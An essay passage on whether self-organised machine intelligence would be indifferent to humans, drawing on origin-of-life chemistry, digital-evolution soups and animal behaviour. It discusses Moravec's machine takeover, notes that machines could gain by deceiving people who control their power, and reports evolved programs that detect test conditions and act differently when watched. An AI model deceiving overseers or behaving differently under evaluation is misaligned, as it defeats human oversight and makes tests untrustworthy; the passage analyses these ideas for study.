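Life is the only known case in which things with goals arose without a designer. Someone who expects a self-organised machine intelligence to be indifferent to humans can therefore argue that living things came from chemicals and have never cared about them, so an intelligence that came from human activity would not care about humans. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) puts both origins into a single history, from the Big Bang through self-sustaining chemistry to machine intelligence. Whether the analogy supports indifference depends on what the chemistry did and which part of it humans resemble.

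### How reactions can sustain themselves

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In 1971 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the idea of an autocatalytic set, a collection of molecules that catalyse one another's formation. Wim Hordijk and the mathematician Mike Steel later gave the idea an exact definition. Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, states it for a network of reactions with a "food set", meaning the molecules that the environment supplies. A group of reactions forms an autocatalytic set if

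1. the group can make all its ingredients from the food by its own reactions, and
2. every reaction in the group has a catalyst that is either food or a product of the group.

Suppose there are two food molecules, a and b, which can join into chains, and three reactions:

| Reaction | Catalyst |
|---|---|
| a + b → ab | aba |
| ab + b → abb | ab |
| ab + a → aba | abb |

These reactions meet both conditions. The first makes ab from food, and the other two need only ab and more food. Each reaction also has a catalyst that one of the three produces. The molecule aba helps to make ab, ab helps to make abb, and abb helps to make aba. *Molecular Diversity Required for the Formation of Autocatalytic Sets* describes this as collective reproduction, because the set makes more of itself although no molecule in it copies itself.

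The loop is hard to start because its first reaction needs aba, and making aba takes ab. Hordijk's answer is that reactions also happen without a catalyst, only more slowly. Here two ab molecules have to form that way. One can then catalyse the other's conversion into abb, which can catalyse the first one's conversion into aba. If a and b joined once a year in some small pool without a catalyst, and a million times as often with one, the two ab molecules would take about two years to form. Once the loop had closed, it would make a new ab every 32 seconds.

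Nobody chose these reactions to keep the set going. Molecules a and b join because of their shapes and charges, and they would join just as readily if this did nothing to sustain the set. The set depends on a and b, its food, only in the sense that it stops when either runs out, just as convection cells depend on the cook. Nothing in it registers how much is left or could be concerned about either molecule.

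Kauffman thought such sets were hard to avoid. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* describes his result that they always appear in a simple model once the network of chains is large enough. With two kinds of unit and chains of up to ten units, there are 2,046 different chains and about 16,000 ways to make one by joining two shorter ones. With chains of up to 20 units, there are about two million chains and 38 million ways. If every chain has the same small chance of catalysing any given reaction, the average chain catalyses about 2,300 times as many reactions in the larger network, so as the network grows, it must eventually contain chains that catalyse one another's formation.

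Real molecules may not be nearly so versatile. But according to *Origins of Life* (2017), a review of the field, later work showed that catalysis needs to grow only linearly with the length of the longest chain. If that length doubles, the average molecule has to catalyse at most about twice as many reactions, which is easier to believe. Chemists have also built simple autocatalytic networks in the laboratory from RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) and from peptides (short pieces of protein).

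### What nobody has explained

An autocatalytic set is far from being a cell. *Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets* calls such sets necessary for life but not sufficient. In *Autocatalytic Sets Arising in a Combinatorial Model of Chemical Evolution*, Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman (2022) treat it as an open question how chemistry produced a coherent, self-reproducing collection of molecules, and offer these sets as one possible answer.

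Other reactions can use up a set's molecules, a problem that *The Universe Learning Itself* also raises. Suppose each ab in the toy network leads to an average of 1.5 new ones before it breaks up or drifts away. If a side reaction turns 40% of the ab into something useless, that figure drops to 0.9 and the set dies out. Something also has to keep the molecules close together, as a membrane does in a cell.

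Heredity is another difficulty. The toy set cannot vary, because losing any of its three reactions stops the other two. Hordijk describes a four-reaction set that contains smaller self-sustaining sets of three and two reactions, so it could lose the reactions outside a smaller set and continue. It is uncertain whether such variation could have supported evolution before there were genes, and researchers still disagree about whether self-sustaining chemistry or a self-copying molecule came first.

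The astrophysicist Joseph Silk points out in *The Limits of Our Knowledge* (2019) that we know only that life began at least once, on Earth. That one case shows that goals can arise without a designer, but not how likely this was, because anyone able to ask lives on a planet where it happened. An origin-of-life researcher writing for HuffPost went further and said we will never know for sure how life started, since nobody was there to watch.

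### Genetic takeover

Two later episodes seem to bear more directly on what would happen to humans. One is genetic takeover, in which later replicators develop on earlier ones and then replace them. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith developed the idea from the mid-1960s and popularised it in *Seven Clues to the Origin of Life* (1985). He suggested that the earliest replicators were clay crystals. Clay grows in layers, and a new layer can repeat irregularities in the one beneath it. If the crystal breaks, each piece can carry the pattern and keep growing. A pattern that made clay stickier, for example, might help it stay in a stream bed where more clay could form.

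On this account, some clays happened to promote the formation of organic molecules, which helped those clays spread. Eventually some of the organic molecules could copy themselves without the clay, and did it better. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffolding under a stone arch, which builders need until the last stone is in place and can then take away.

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that human culture still needs human bodies, but that machines do more to maintain it every year. He thought the new takeover would be complete when machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. He saw the machines as humanity's children and did not find this prospect alarming. He also expected that people might be able to transfer their own minds into them.

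Cairns-Smith's clay hypothesis has few defenders today. Experiments have shown that montmorillonite, a common clay, helps the building blocks of RNA join into chains. Clay may well have had a part in the origin of life, but that role does not make it a replicator. In 2007 the chemist Bart Kahr and colleagues tested whether crystals can pass on their defects, using potassium hydrogen phthalate instead of clay. They split crystals with known defects and grew new ones from the pieces. The new crystals repeated the old defects but added so many of their own that the inherited pattern would soon have disappeared.

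Accuracy matters because errors can cancel a replicator's advantage. If a pattern has L features and each copies correctly with probability q, a share qᴸ of the copies is perfect. A pattern that leaves σ times as many copies as its competitors will keep its lead only if

σqᴸ > 1.

If a pattern has 100 features and each is copied with 99% accuracy, 37% of the copies are perfect, and the pattern has to leave more than 2.7 times as many copies as the imperfect versions to persist. With 95% accuracy, only 0.6% are perfect, and it would have to leave about 170 times as many. Computers copy files with almost no errors, so the copying errors that probably ruled out clay would not rule out Moravec's machines. But if clay was never a replicator, its supposed replacement is not a precedent.

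Biologists have better evidence for a different takeover. Many think early life kept its genes in RNA until DNA, which is more stable, took over that job. RNA is still in every cell, where it carries instructions from the DNA and helps to build proteins. Even in Cairns-Smith's account, clay stopped being a replicator but is still plentiful. However, clay needs nothing from living things, whereas people who lost their place in the economy could also lose their food.

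### The Great Oxidation

The other episode is the Great Oxidation, when waste from one group of microbes changed living conditions for all the rest. Cyanobacteria use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as a by-product. About 2.4 billion years ago, this oxygen began to accumulate in the atmosphere. In *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025) report that sulphur in older rocks indicates an earlier oxygen level below a ten-millionth of an atmosphere. They propose that oxygen then rose to 2% of the air, at least 200,000 times as much.

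They think oxygen stopped rising there because cyanobacteria use an enzyme called nitrogenase to take nitrogen from the air, and 2% oxygen is enough to inhibit it. If so, the waste held back the organisms that produced it. *How did life survive Earth's great oxygenation?* (2016) argues that cyanobacteria were the first organisms to face oxygen's toxic effects, and probably survived because some of their existing chemical systems happened to protect them. They did not release oxygen to clear away competitors.

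Popular accounts describe what followed as a catastrophe for anaerobes, organisms that live without oxygen. In Discover's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*, the geochemist Simon Poulton says it was arguably "the biggest poisoning event of Earth's history". *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the extinction of anaerobes one of the most disastrous biological events ever. It assumes that oxygen rose to a pressure of about 150 millimetres of mercury, close to today's level, whereas Trost and colleagues' limit of 2% is equivalent to about 15. *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System during Earth's Middle History* mentions estimates that the level was low and variable at first, which would have made it easier for microbes to find refuge.

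There is little direct evidence that rising oxygen caused a mass extinction. In his 2002 book *Oxygen*, the biochemist Nick Lane argued that no solid evidence supports an "oxygen holocaust". According to a 2003 review in *American Scientist*, Lane thought that sunlight had always produced a little oxygen by breaking up water vapour, so life had developed defences long before the level rose.

Genetic studies give this some support. The magazine Eos reports a reconstruction in which microbes had enzymes for dealing with reactive forms of oxygen a billion years before the Great Oxidation. *Adaptation of Fe-S Cluster Assembly to Rising O2 Levels over Geological Time* dates a protein linked to oxygen tolerance to about 2.67 billion years ago. Trost and colleagues are sceptical of early dates for enzymes that use oxygen, because microbes often pass genes to unrelated microbes, so a gene's history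 can differ from that of the microbes carrying it. They also think there was practically no oxygen before the Great Oxidation, so microbes would have had less need for early defences.

Microbes rarely leave fossils that would reveal an extinction, so researchers have looked for indirect signs. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compares communities in a present-day habitat that resembles the early Earth. The communities without oxygen were far more diverse than those in water exposed to it, and the paper infers from this that oxygen cut back many ancient lineages. But a comparison of where microbes can live now cannot show how many kinds died out more than two billion years ago.

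A later die-off is better supported. Stanford University's *Ancient die-off greater than the dinosaur extinction* describes an enormous drop in the amount of life about 2.05 billion years ago, which geochemists inferred from the mineral barite in Canadian rocks. They link the drop to exhausted nutrients and falling oxygen, so it does not show that the first rise in oxygen killed the anaerobes.

In *Phylogenomic Evidence for the Origin of Obligate Anaerobic Anammox Bacteria*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2022) date the origin of one group of anaerobes to around the time of the Great Oxidation. These bacteria cannot grow where oxygen is present, but they feed on nitrogen compounds that other microbes use oxygen to make. Many older lineages adapted to oxygen instead. *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation* (2025) infers that most of the major groups of bacteria began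 as anaerobes and started using oxygen later.

Some bacteria that cannot grow in oxygen still live where it does not reach, including the intestines of mammals. According to *Rational engineering of facultative anaerobiosis enables commensal survival in the oxygenated gut*, the cells that line the gut use up the oxygen that seeps in from the blood. This keeps the gut habitable for the bacteria, even though the animal itself needs oxygen. The bacteria help feed those cells, so the arrangement does not require the animal or the bacteria to care about each other.

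### Which part humans would play

To reach a conclusion about humans, someone has to decide what in this history they correspond to, and each choice leads somewhere different.

| Humans correspond to | What happened in the history of life | What this would suggest for humans |
|---|---|---|
| The food molecules | Reactions used them up | The intelligence consumes people or what they live on |
| Catalysts that the environment supplies | Reactions needed them but did not use them up | It depends on people without harming them |
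| The Sun | Life came to depend on it and could not affect it | It depends on people, who lose nothing by this |
| Clay, if it was a replicator | It lost that role and remained as a material | People lose control but do not necessarily die |
| RNA | It lost one function and kept others | People survive as working parts |
| Anaerobes | Another organism's waste changed their surroundings | People suffer from side effects, and some adapt or find refuge |

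In supplying text, humans are more like catalysts than food molecules, at least as long as the machines don't also want people's land and energy. A reaction uses up its food molecules, but a program can read a book without using it up.

People who run power stations supply machines with energy, much as the Sun supplies most life. But people can cut off the supply, so machines could gain by pleasing or deceiving them, whereas no plant can influence the Sun.

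Anaerobes are the closest match to people in one respect, because they were living things with needs of their own and another organism's success could harm them. People who expect machines to do harm are also the most likely to choose this example. But the history of life gives no rule for choosing among these roles, so anyone who chooses anaerobes because they expect harm has assumed the conclusion. People could also fill several roles at once, or move from one to another. In Cairns-Smith's account, clay began as a replicator and ended as discarded scaffolding.

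### What the chemicals lacked

The chemicals that life came from had no preferences. Carbon dioxide does not fare well or badly, so nothing about it could concern a cell. Life has never cared about its ingredients, but that does not show whether it would care about something that can fare well or badly.

Anaerobes could at least be harmed, but the cyanobacteria that harmed them had no nervous systems and no way to represent another organism's needs, so they could not have been considerate even if it had benefited them. The claim about machines concerns an intelligence that could understand what people want and would disregard it, and neither the first cells nor the cyanobacteria are an example of that.

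Chemicals also could not object or make plans, and microbes could respond to oxygen mostly by evolving. If the change took a million years, a bacterium that divided once a day had 365 million generations to adapt. Humans would have about 40,000 generations in the same time, and machines could transform the environment within a single human generation. People would therefore have less opportunity than anaerobic microbes did to adapt by evolving, but they can notice a danger within days, warn one another and switch off a power supply.

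Life carries traces of where it came from. The enzyme nitrogenase still fails in the presence of oxygen, more than two billion years after the air first contained much of it. A machine intelligence that arose on the internet might likewise keep traces of the human activity around it, and these could include a record of what people value. The chemistry that gave rise to life held no such record, because molecules have no values. The record would make it easier for the machine to learn what people want, but would not necessarily make it care. A sealed simulation of random programs would contain no record of human values, so it would be more closely comparable to chemistry.

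The history of life shows that order can arise without anyone intending it, and that an organism can transform a planet and harm others without intending anything. But this does not make a mind any more likely to be indifferent to humans.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the reason clear. Let I be the hypothesis that minds without a designer are usually indifferent to whatever they arose from, C the hypothesis that they usually have some concern for it, and E the evidence that early life was indifferent. Then

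P(I | E) / P(C | E) = [P(I) / P(C)] × [P(E | I) / P(E | C)].

Early life had no minds, so it would have been indifferent whichever hypothesis is true. P(E | I) and P(E | C) are therefore both practically 1, and so is their ratio. Someone who thought indifference twice as likely as concern before hearing about autocatalytic sets and cyanobacteria should still think it twice as likely afterwards.

The undesigned process that produced cyanobacteria later produced minds, some of which care about others, such as people who sit up all night with a sick dog. This care took about four billion years to evolve, and it evolved among animals that raised their young and lived in groups. If the origin of life counts as a precedent for machine intelligence, these animals are as much a part of that precedent as the microbes are.

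## What has emerged in computers without a designer

Nobody can rerun the origin of life, but a programmer can fill a computer's memory with random instructions, run them and see what appears. These experiments give some idea of how far computation can develop without a designer and what the resulting programs respond to.

Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, considered whether a large enough network of randomly connected artificial neurons might begin to think on its own. He called this "a seductive idea" because people could then build an intelligence without first understanding one. But he thought the idea was no practical help to a builder, because it explains neither how to construct such a network nor why it would work.

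Hillis had already written a simulation in which hundreds of thousands of small programs sorted numbers, and those that sorted quickly and accurately were more likely to survive and breed. After tens of thousands of generations the programs were very efficient, but he could not explain in detail how they worked. He admitted that if the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it. Nobody designed the sorting programs, but Hillis chose their task and programmed how they bred.

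### Barricelli's numbers and Ray's ancestor

The earliest known experiments on artificial organisms date from 1953, when the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to see whether numbers could evolve. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) describes his work and replicates some of it. Barricelli had room for a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a number. In every generation, a number reappeared that many cells away, so a 5 in cell 10 reappeared in cell 15. If cell 15 had just held another number, the 5 also made a second copy, in a position determined by that other number. A number could therefore multiply only when other numbers were present, and groups formed that reproduced together.

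Some groups repaired themselves after damage. Others were parasites that could reproduce only beside a host. But evolution did not keep producing new forms when a single set of rules applied to the whole row. Later, when groups competed for the same place, Barricelli had them play a simple game and let the winner reproduce. Their play improved over the generations.

The biologist Thomas Ray began his simulation, Tierra, with a program that could already copy itself. In *The Tierran Ancestor*, Ray (1995) explains that he wrote this program by hand to help debug the simulator, and gave it no other ability. The program has 80 instructions. It finds its beginning and end, works out its length, reserves that much memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time.

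Its descendants soon became shorter and faster. Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, reported that the smallest had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Parasites also appeared, as did hosts immune to them. Ray had planned none of this, but he had supplied the first replicator, so Tierra could not show whether one would arise by itself.

### Ray's alien intelligence

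Ray hoped that digital evolution would eventually produce much more than parasites. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, he proposed wildlife reserves in computer networks, where programs could evolve on idle processor time. Digital naturalists would search the reserves for useful programs, as people once found rice and chickens in nature. He thought an intelligence might emerge there that would be "fundamentally alien" but would "complement rather than duplicate our talents and abilities".

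To explain why machine intelligence would be alien, Ray imagined robots that have never heard of organic life. One of them brings in a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. Ray was sure that the robots would never think of neurons, and he thought people are just as badly placed to guess what kind of intelligence suits a computer. Ray (1995) suggested in *Natural Evolution in an Artificial Medium* that people might have difficulty even recognising such a mind. Ray (1996) wrote in *Forget the Turing Test* that its pleasures and pains would be completely alien to us.

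An intelligence could complement human abilities without taking any interest in humans, just as rice does by making starch from sunlight. Ray describes what the intelligence could do, but gives no reason to expect that it would do it for people. It would also be hard to limit the programs in his reserves to spare processor time. A program that found a way to use more would leave more copies than its neighbours, so selection would favour programs that broke the rule.

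Ray was unsure whether such an intelligence would emerge. He pointed out that the programs people had evolved so far contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information, and that nobody knew whether evolution would be as creative in computers as it had been in chemistry.

### A soup of random programs

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether replicators would appear without a programmer writing the first one. Their main soup contained 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in their language. The instructions move two markers along the string, raise or lower a byte by one, copy a byte from one marker's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of the program in a loop. A random program contains two or three instructions on average, and the other bytes do nothing.

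The experiment then repeats a few steps:

1. The computer picks two programs at random and joins them end to end, which gives 128 bytes.
2. It runs these as one program, up to a fixed limit.
3. It cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup.
4. It changes a small share of the bytes in the soup at random.

The instructions and the data they work on are in the same 128 bytes, so a running program can rewrite both itself and its partner. The computer never scores, adds or removes programs.

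At first most encounters produce nothing notable. But eventually a program may contain a loop that copies one byte, moves both markers and starts again. If it runs first in a pair, it overwrites its partner with a copy of itself, much as an autocatalytic set makes more of itself from its food. Both copies then return to the soup, where each can overwrite another partner. If the number of copies doubled in every round, or epoch, one replicator could fill the soup in 17 epochs. In practice many replicators disappear early, because when one comes second in a pair, the first program may overwrite it.

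To find out when a replicator had taken over, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured

H − K/n,

where H is the information per byte if one looks only at how often each byte value occurs, n is the number of bytes, and K is the number of bits that the whole soup takes up after compression. Random bytes have an H of 8 bits and cannot be compressed, so the result is 8 − 8 = 0. A soup of nothing but zeros also scores 0, because both terms are practically zero. But if the soup consists of copies of one varied program with an H of 4 bits, it compresses to almost nothing and scores close to 4. The measure therefore rises when the same complicated pattern appears over and over.

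In 1,000 runs, replicators took over 40% of the soups within about 16,000 epochs. The controls tested whether luck could explain this:

- When the experimenters stopped after 128 epochs, only 3 soups in 1,000 had changed over, so few of the successes could have come from replicators that were there at the start.
- When they added one handwritten replicator, it took over 22% of the soups within 128 epochs.
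- When they turned off random mutation and fixed the order of the encounters in advance, replicators took over about half of the soups.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

The result depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, another language, the shortest replicator the experimenters could write took 60 bytes, and none appeared. They then devised a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but still no replicator appeared after billions of runs. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular sequence is about one in 10⁶⁰. Other sequences might work too, but there would have to be an enormous number of them to make success likely.

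A system that can compute anything does not necessarily produce replicators either. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed one that can carry out any computation but cannot support replication, apart from trivial cases such as a colour spreading. It contains separate units that can each perform any computation but halt as soon as they meet another unit or enter its territory, so none can pass anything on. Anyone who expects replicators to arise on the internet therefore has to consider how programs there interact, as well as how much they can compute.

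### Simpler explanations

In July 2026, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari, who had both worked on the 2024 experiment, joined three colleagues at Google in questioning part of its interpretation. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier method could detect a replicator only once it had taken over. The team developed a test for single programs. They run a program next to random bytes, then run the copy next to new random bytes, and continue for five rounds. They repeat this process several times and count the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

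With this test they could measure how many programs each method had to produce, on average, before the first replicator appeared.

| Method | Programs tested | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, every byte value equally likely | 29 million | 6 times as many |
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5 million | the same |
| Random programs, with the byte frequencies that soups write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | one third |
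| Random programs, half of whose bytes are instructions | 450,000 | one eleventh |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | one fifty-third |

The number 64 helps because a program can use it to place the two markers exactly one program length apart, so each byte goes to the matching position in the partner.

Generating programs at random thus produced replicators much faster than letting programs interact, as long as the experimenters chose a good mixture of bytes. The same was true of mutating programs gradually, with about one byte in 100 changing at each step. This took about a million programs with the best mixture, but 440 million when every byte value was equally likely. Knierim and colleagues conclude that encounters between programs are not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. They mostly used a different version of the language from the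 2024 experiment, so their counts do not directly explain the 40% figure from 2024.

This makes the first replicator less mysterious, but people still played a part in its origin. The experimenters could choose a good mixture because they knew which bytes were instructions. If they had not known this and had made every value equally likely, the interacting soup would have produced a replicator about six times faster than random sampling. The memory of real computers on the internet is full of working code, so replicators might arise there more easily than in a random soup, but they would be assembled from pieces that people wrote.

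A replicator still has to meet other programs to spread, because it spreads by overwriting them. Knierim and colleagues also studied mergers, in which a program copies together bytes that no program had copied together before. When they cancelled all but the simplest mergers, replicators still appeared but did not take over the soup. Even when they prohibited copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, a replicator appeared in 40% of the runs within 50 million epochs.

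These results weaken one argument for expecting a partnership between humans and machines. Agüera y Arcas has used experiments with self-copying programs to support his view that life grows more complex mainly when simple replicators merge. In these soups, the first replicators can arise without earlier mergers. He and his co-authors still think living things make powerful use of recombined genes, but they no longer consider encounters in this soup a good model of that process.

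### Copying and problem-solving together

A replicator that only copies itself is not becoming more intelligent. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, which the Google team also released in July 2026, describes the effects of giving programs more chances to reproduce when they solved problems.

The experimenters started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written for an emulated Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They divided the programs among 32 areas and assigned each area a polynomial, such as 2n or n² + n. Before an encounter, a program had to calculate its area's polynomial for three numbers between 0 and 15. If it failed, the encounter had a 30% chance of going ahead. Success raised the chance to nearly 100%, less a small deduction for the number of steps the program had taken. Most partners were neighbours, but 5% came from anywhere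 in the population.

Solving the problem did not copy the program, so a program that could copy itself would sooner or later overwrite even a very good solver that could not. In terms of the Price equation, the experimenters had made solving covary with copying, but only among programs that could already copy themselves.

The first successful replicators had no loop. They copied themselves two bytes at a time and needed all 32 bytes to do it, which left no room for arithmetic. As they spread, they overwrote programs that had solved their problems, and the number of solved problems fell. Later, replicators appeared that used a Z80 instruction for copying a whole block of memory. These could copy themselves with as few as four bytes, which left 28 free, and the number of solved problems began to rise.

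The compact replicators also won in soups without problems, because mutation was less likely to break them, but they took longer. When the experimenters disabled the block-copy instruction and all but one of its close relatives, programs evolved a loop that used the remaining instruction, which copies a single byte at a time. Without problems to solve, this replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. So by choosing the problems, people influenced how the programs reproduced as well as what they calculated.

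Over a million epochs, populations solved most of the easy problems and a few of the hard ones. The experimenters compared these populations with others in which the computer did the copying and programs had all 32 bytes for arithmetic.

| Problems | Runs that solved them when copying had to evolve | Runs that solved them when copying was built in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | a large majority | a large majority |
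| 10 quadratic | about 50–60% | over 96% |
| 4 cubic | 4–7% | 21–31% |

A little more design therefore made the programs considerably better at their task. The arrangement into areas also mattered. Without encounters between areas, populations solved nothing harder than a linear polynomial. Giving the whole population of 524,288 a single problem did not help much either. Over all such runs, the programs solved at most 15 of the 32 problems.

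Solutions to hard problems usually descended from solutions to easier ones in other areas. One common route led from 2n through n² + n and 2n² + n to n³ + n² + n. Nobody planned this route, but it existed only because the experimenters supplied problems of graded difficulty and let programs move between them.

### What the programs respond to

In a minority of runs, programs came to distinguish the test from a real encounter by the value in register D, a small store in the processor. During the test, the experimenters set this register to the number to be calculated, and during an encounter they set it to zero. Some programs stopped early when the register was not zero, and others skipped the copying.

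Copying during a test is wasted effort because the computer discards the copy afterwards. In the programs that the experimenters analysed, copying took 32 to 46 steps. Under the standard deduction, skipping it raised the chance of an encounter by only two or three percentage points, but selection could still act on that difference.

The only sign these programs had that people were watching was a number in a register, and they would have responded in the same way if a processor fault had put it there. They responded to being watched without knowing about it, much as a flower that opens at dawn responds to the Earth's rotation without representing the Earth.

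No program in the soup represents a human either, although people chose the problems, the areas, the test and the value of register D. Similarly, some barnyard grass came to look like rice because farmers pulled up whatever did not, and this did not require the plants to have any information about farmers. Human choices can thoroughly shape a self-organised system without giving it any information about humans as such, let alone concern for them.

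Hillis tells a story that suggests when this might be different. He imagines apes, some two and a half million years ago, that imitated one another's sounds. Sequences of sounds, which he calls songs, survived only if apes repeated them, so songs that suited a particular mood or activity did well. At first the songs were parasites on the apes' habit of imitation. Then clever apes began to learn from them, for example, whether another ape had found food, and apes that understood songs better had an advantage. Songs and apes came to benefit each other, and the result was human intelligence. Hillis asks readers to treat this as a story, not a theory.

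The programs in the soups come to fit the processor because it does the copying, just as the songs came to fit the apes that copied them. Some programs rely on a quirk of the Z80 processor, which reads the same bytes as different instructions depending on where it starts.

Programs on the internet also run on processors, but people often decide which ones to copy. Replicators there could therefore come to fit people, as Hillis's songs came to fit the apes. They would not have to be useful to people, just as a catchy song does not have to benefit the singer.

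### How far this is from general intelligence

The programs in the 2026 soup are very far from general intelligence. The experimenters counted a problem as solved if at least 10% of an area's programs gave the right answer for all 16 possible inputs. Each answer was a single byte, so a list of all the answers would take up only 16 bytes, half the length of a program. The problems were also all polynomials, even in a larger experiment with 64 areas, where a population evolved an exact solution for n⁶ + n² + n, an impressive result for 32 bytes.

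A 32-byte program contains 256 bits. The smallest genome of any naturally occurring bacterium that researchers can grow by itself has about 580,000 letters, each worth two bits, so it is about 4,500 times as large. Nobody knows how much of that difference evolution in a computer could make up. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* mentions that the programs' fixed length and their inability to work on a problem together limit what they can solve.

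Memory is probably not the main obstacle. Hillis estimated that a person's acquired knowledge would fit into about a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. The whole 2026 soup has about 134 million bits, which is within that range, but most of them are repetitions once a replicator has taken over.

Hillis guessed that an emergent system would provide a place where thought could grow, like the ape in his story, but that people would have to inoculate it "with human knowledge" before it became intelligent. He compared this to teaching a child, who can pick up bad ideas as well as good ones. On his account, the first intelligence in such a system would be made largely of human knowledge. It would know a great deal about people from the start, but like a child, it might or might not come to care about them.

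These systems seem far from general intelligence, and longer polynomials would do little to change that judgement. It would matter more if a program could work out a new rule from a few examples during its own lifetime, without its descendants having to evolve the answer, or if a soup kept producing new abilities after the experimenters stopped adding problems. Barricelli's row did not do the latter under a single set of rules, and the 2026 experiment did not test it.

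Even a general problem-solver might have no interest in humans, so testing for interest would need a separate experiment. The experimenters could let a person decide which parts of a soup to erase, and give the programs records of that person's earlier choices. If programs came to predict the choices and move out of the way, they would be paying attention to a human because they had a stake in what the human did. To look for concern, the experimenters could let programs help or hinder the person at some disadvantage to themselves, and then make sure that helping no longer improved their chances of survival. Selection should gradually remove a habit that brings a disadvantage and no benefit. If the programs went on helping long after selection should have removed the habit, and found new ways to help when the old ones stopped working, their stake alone would be unlikely to explain it.

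## Whether animals are indifferent to humans

The programs in a digital soup are too simple to recognise a person. Many animals can, and nobody designed their minds either, so they are better evidence of how an undesigned mind treats humans. How they behave towards people depends heavily on whether people have hunted them, helped them find food, bred them or left them alone.

### Animals with little to fear

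When Charles Darwin landed on Saint Paul's Rocks, off Brazil, the birds were so tame that he thought he could have killed any number of them with his geological hammer. Scientific American's *Docile Island Animals Face Invader Threat* recounts his explanation that animals on remote islands were less wary because they had few or no predators. Biologists call this island tameness. It is the closest thing in nature to a test of how a mind that developed without humans treats them.

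Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, made the first comparison across a large group of animals. They collected published measurements for 66 species of lizard, 25 of them from islands, and left out populations that had grown used to people. For each measurement, a researcher had walked steadily towards a lizard and noted how close they came before it ran.

Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, especially on islands further from the mainland. In these data, the median distance at which a lizard ran from a person was about 1.7 metres on islands and 2.5 metres on the mainland. The difference was much larger for chuckwallas, which are big desert lizards. They ran at 18.9 metres on the mainland, while related species ran at 4.5 metres on an island 11 kilometres offshore and at 1.4 metres on one 37 kilometres offshore. The island chuckwallas let people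 come closer even though they were bigger, and bigger lizards usually run sooner.

Running away interrupts feeding and basking, so a lizard does better to stay put if the danger is small enough. It gains by running when

pL > c,

where p is the chance that the approaching animal will kill it if it stays, L is what it would lose by dying, and c is the cost of running. On an island without predators p is close to zero, so selection favours lizards that don't bother to run.

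The study doesn't quite test what happens without humans, though. Of the 25 island species, 13 are anoles from Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, where millions of people live. Most of the islands lacked a full set of predators, which may explain the tameness. That explanation is partly conjecture, since Cooper and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that fewer predators caused it. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of research on island behaviour, likewise warns that many studies suggest a cause without demonstrating it.

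Comparisons among islands give the explanation some support. Brock, Bednekoff and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of antipredator behavior in an island lizard species, Podarcis erhardii*, studied Aegean wall lizards on islands that differ in their predators and in how long ago they separated from the mainland. The study covered 37 islands, and the lizards ran sooner where there were more kinds of predator and later where the island had been isolated for longer, according to innovations report's *Predators and Isolation Shape the Evolution of ‘Island Tameness,’ Providing Conservation Insights*.

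Not all animals are indifferent to humans. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that when researchers chased lizards, 58.2% of 146 escaped on seven islands, compared with 14.4% of 160 on the neighbouring peninsula. The paper's full title suggests that people may have collected too many specimens on the islands. If so, the island lizards were warier because humans had become their predators.

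Even the tamest species in Cooper and colleagues' data, a lava lizard from the Galápagos, ran when a person came within about 40 centimetres. Lizards have a general response to large things that approach them, and a human triggers it even if no human has ever harmed them. A machine intelligence that had never encountered people might similarly take them at first for something it already knew, such as a rival program or a source of energy, and respond accordingly.

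### Animals that people hunt

People have hunted in and around South Africa's Kruger National Park for a very long time and still do, partly illegally. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human “super predator” pervades the South African savanna*, tested whether the animals there fear humans more than they fear lions. They put a camera and a loudspeaker at each of 21 waterholes for six weeks of the dry season. When an animal came within range, the camera started recording, and three seconds later the speaker played ten seconds of sound.

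There were five kinds of sound, all at the same volume:

- people talking calmly in Tsonga, Northern Sotho, Afrikaans or English
- lions snarling and growling
- dogs barking
- gunshots
- local birds, as a control

The team used 8 to 14 recordings of each kind, so that no single recording could decide the result. The people who scored the videos watched them without sound. They counted 4,238 separate visits in which an animal heard one of the sounds.

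Zanette and colleagues found that animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from the sound of lions, and left the waterhole 40% faster. Of 19 species (counting eight small carnivores as one), 18 ran more often or left sooner on hearing people than on hearing lions. The difference was statistically significant for nine species when each was analysed separately. Barking dogs and gunshots caused no more alarm than lions did.

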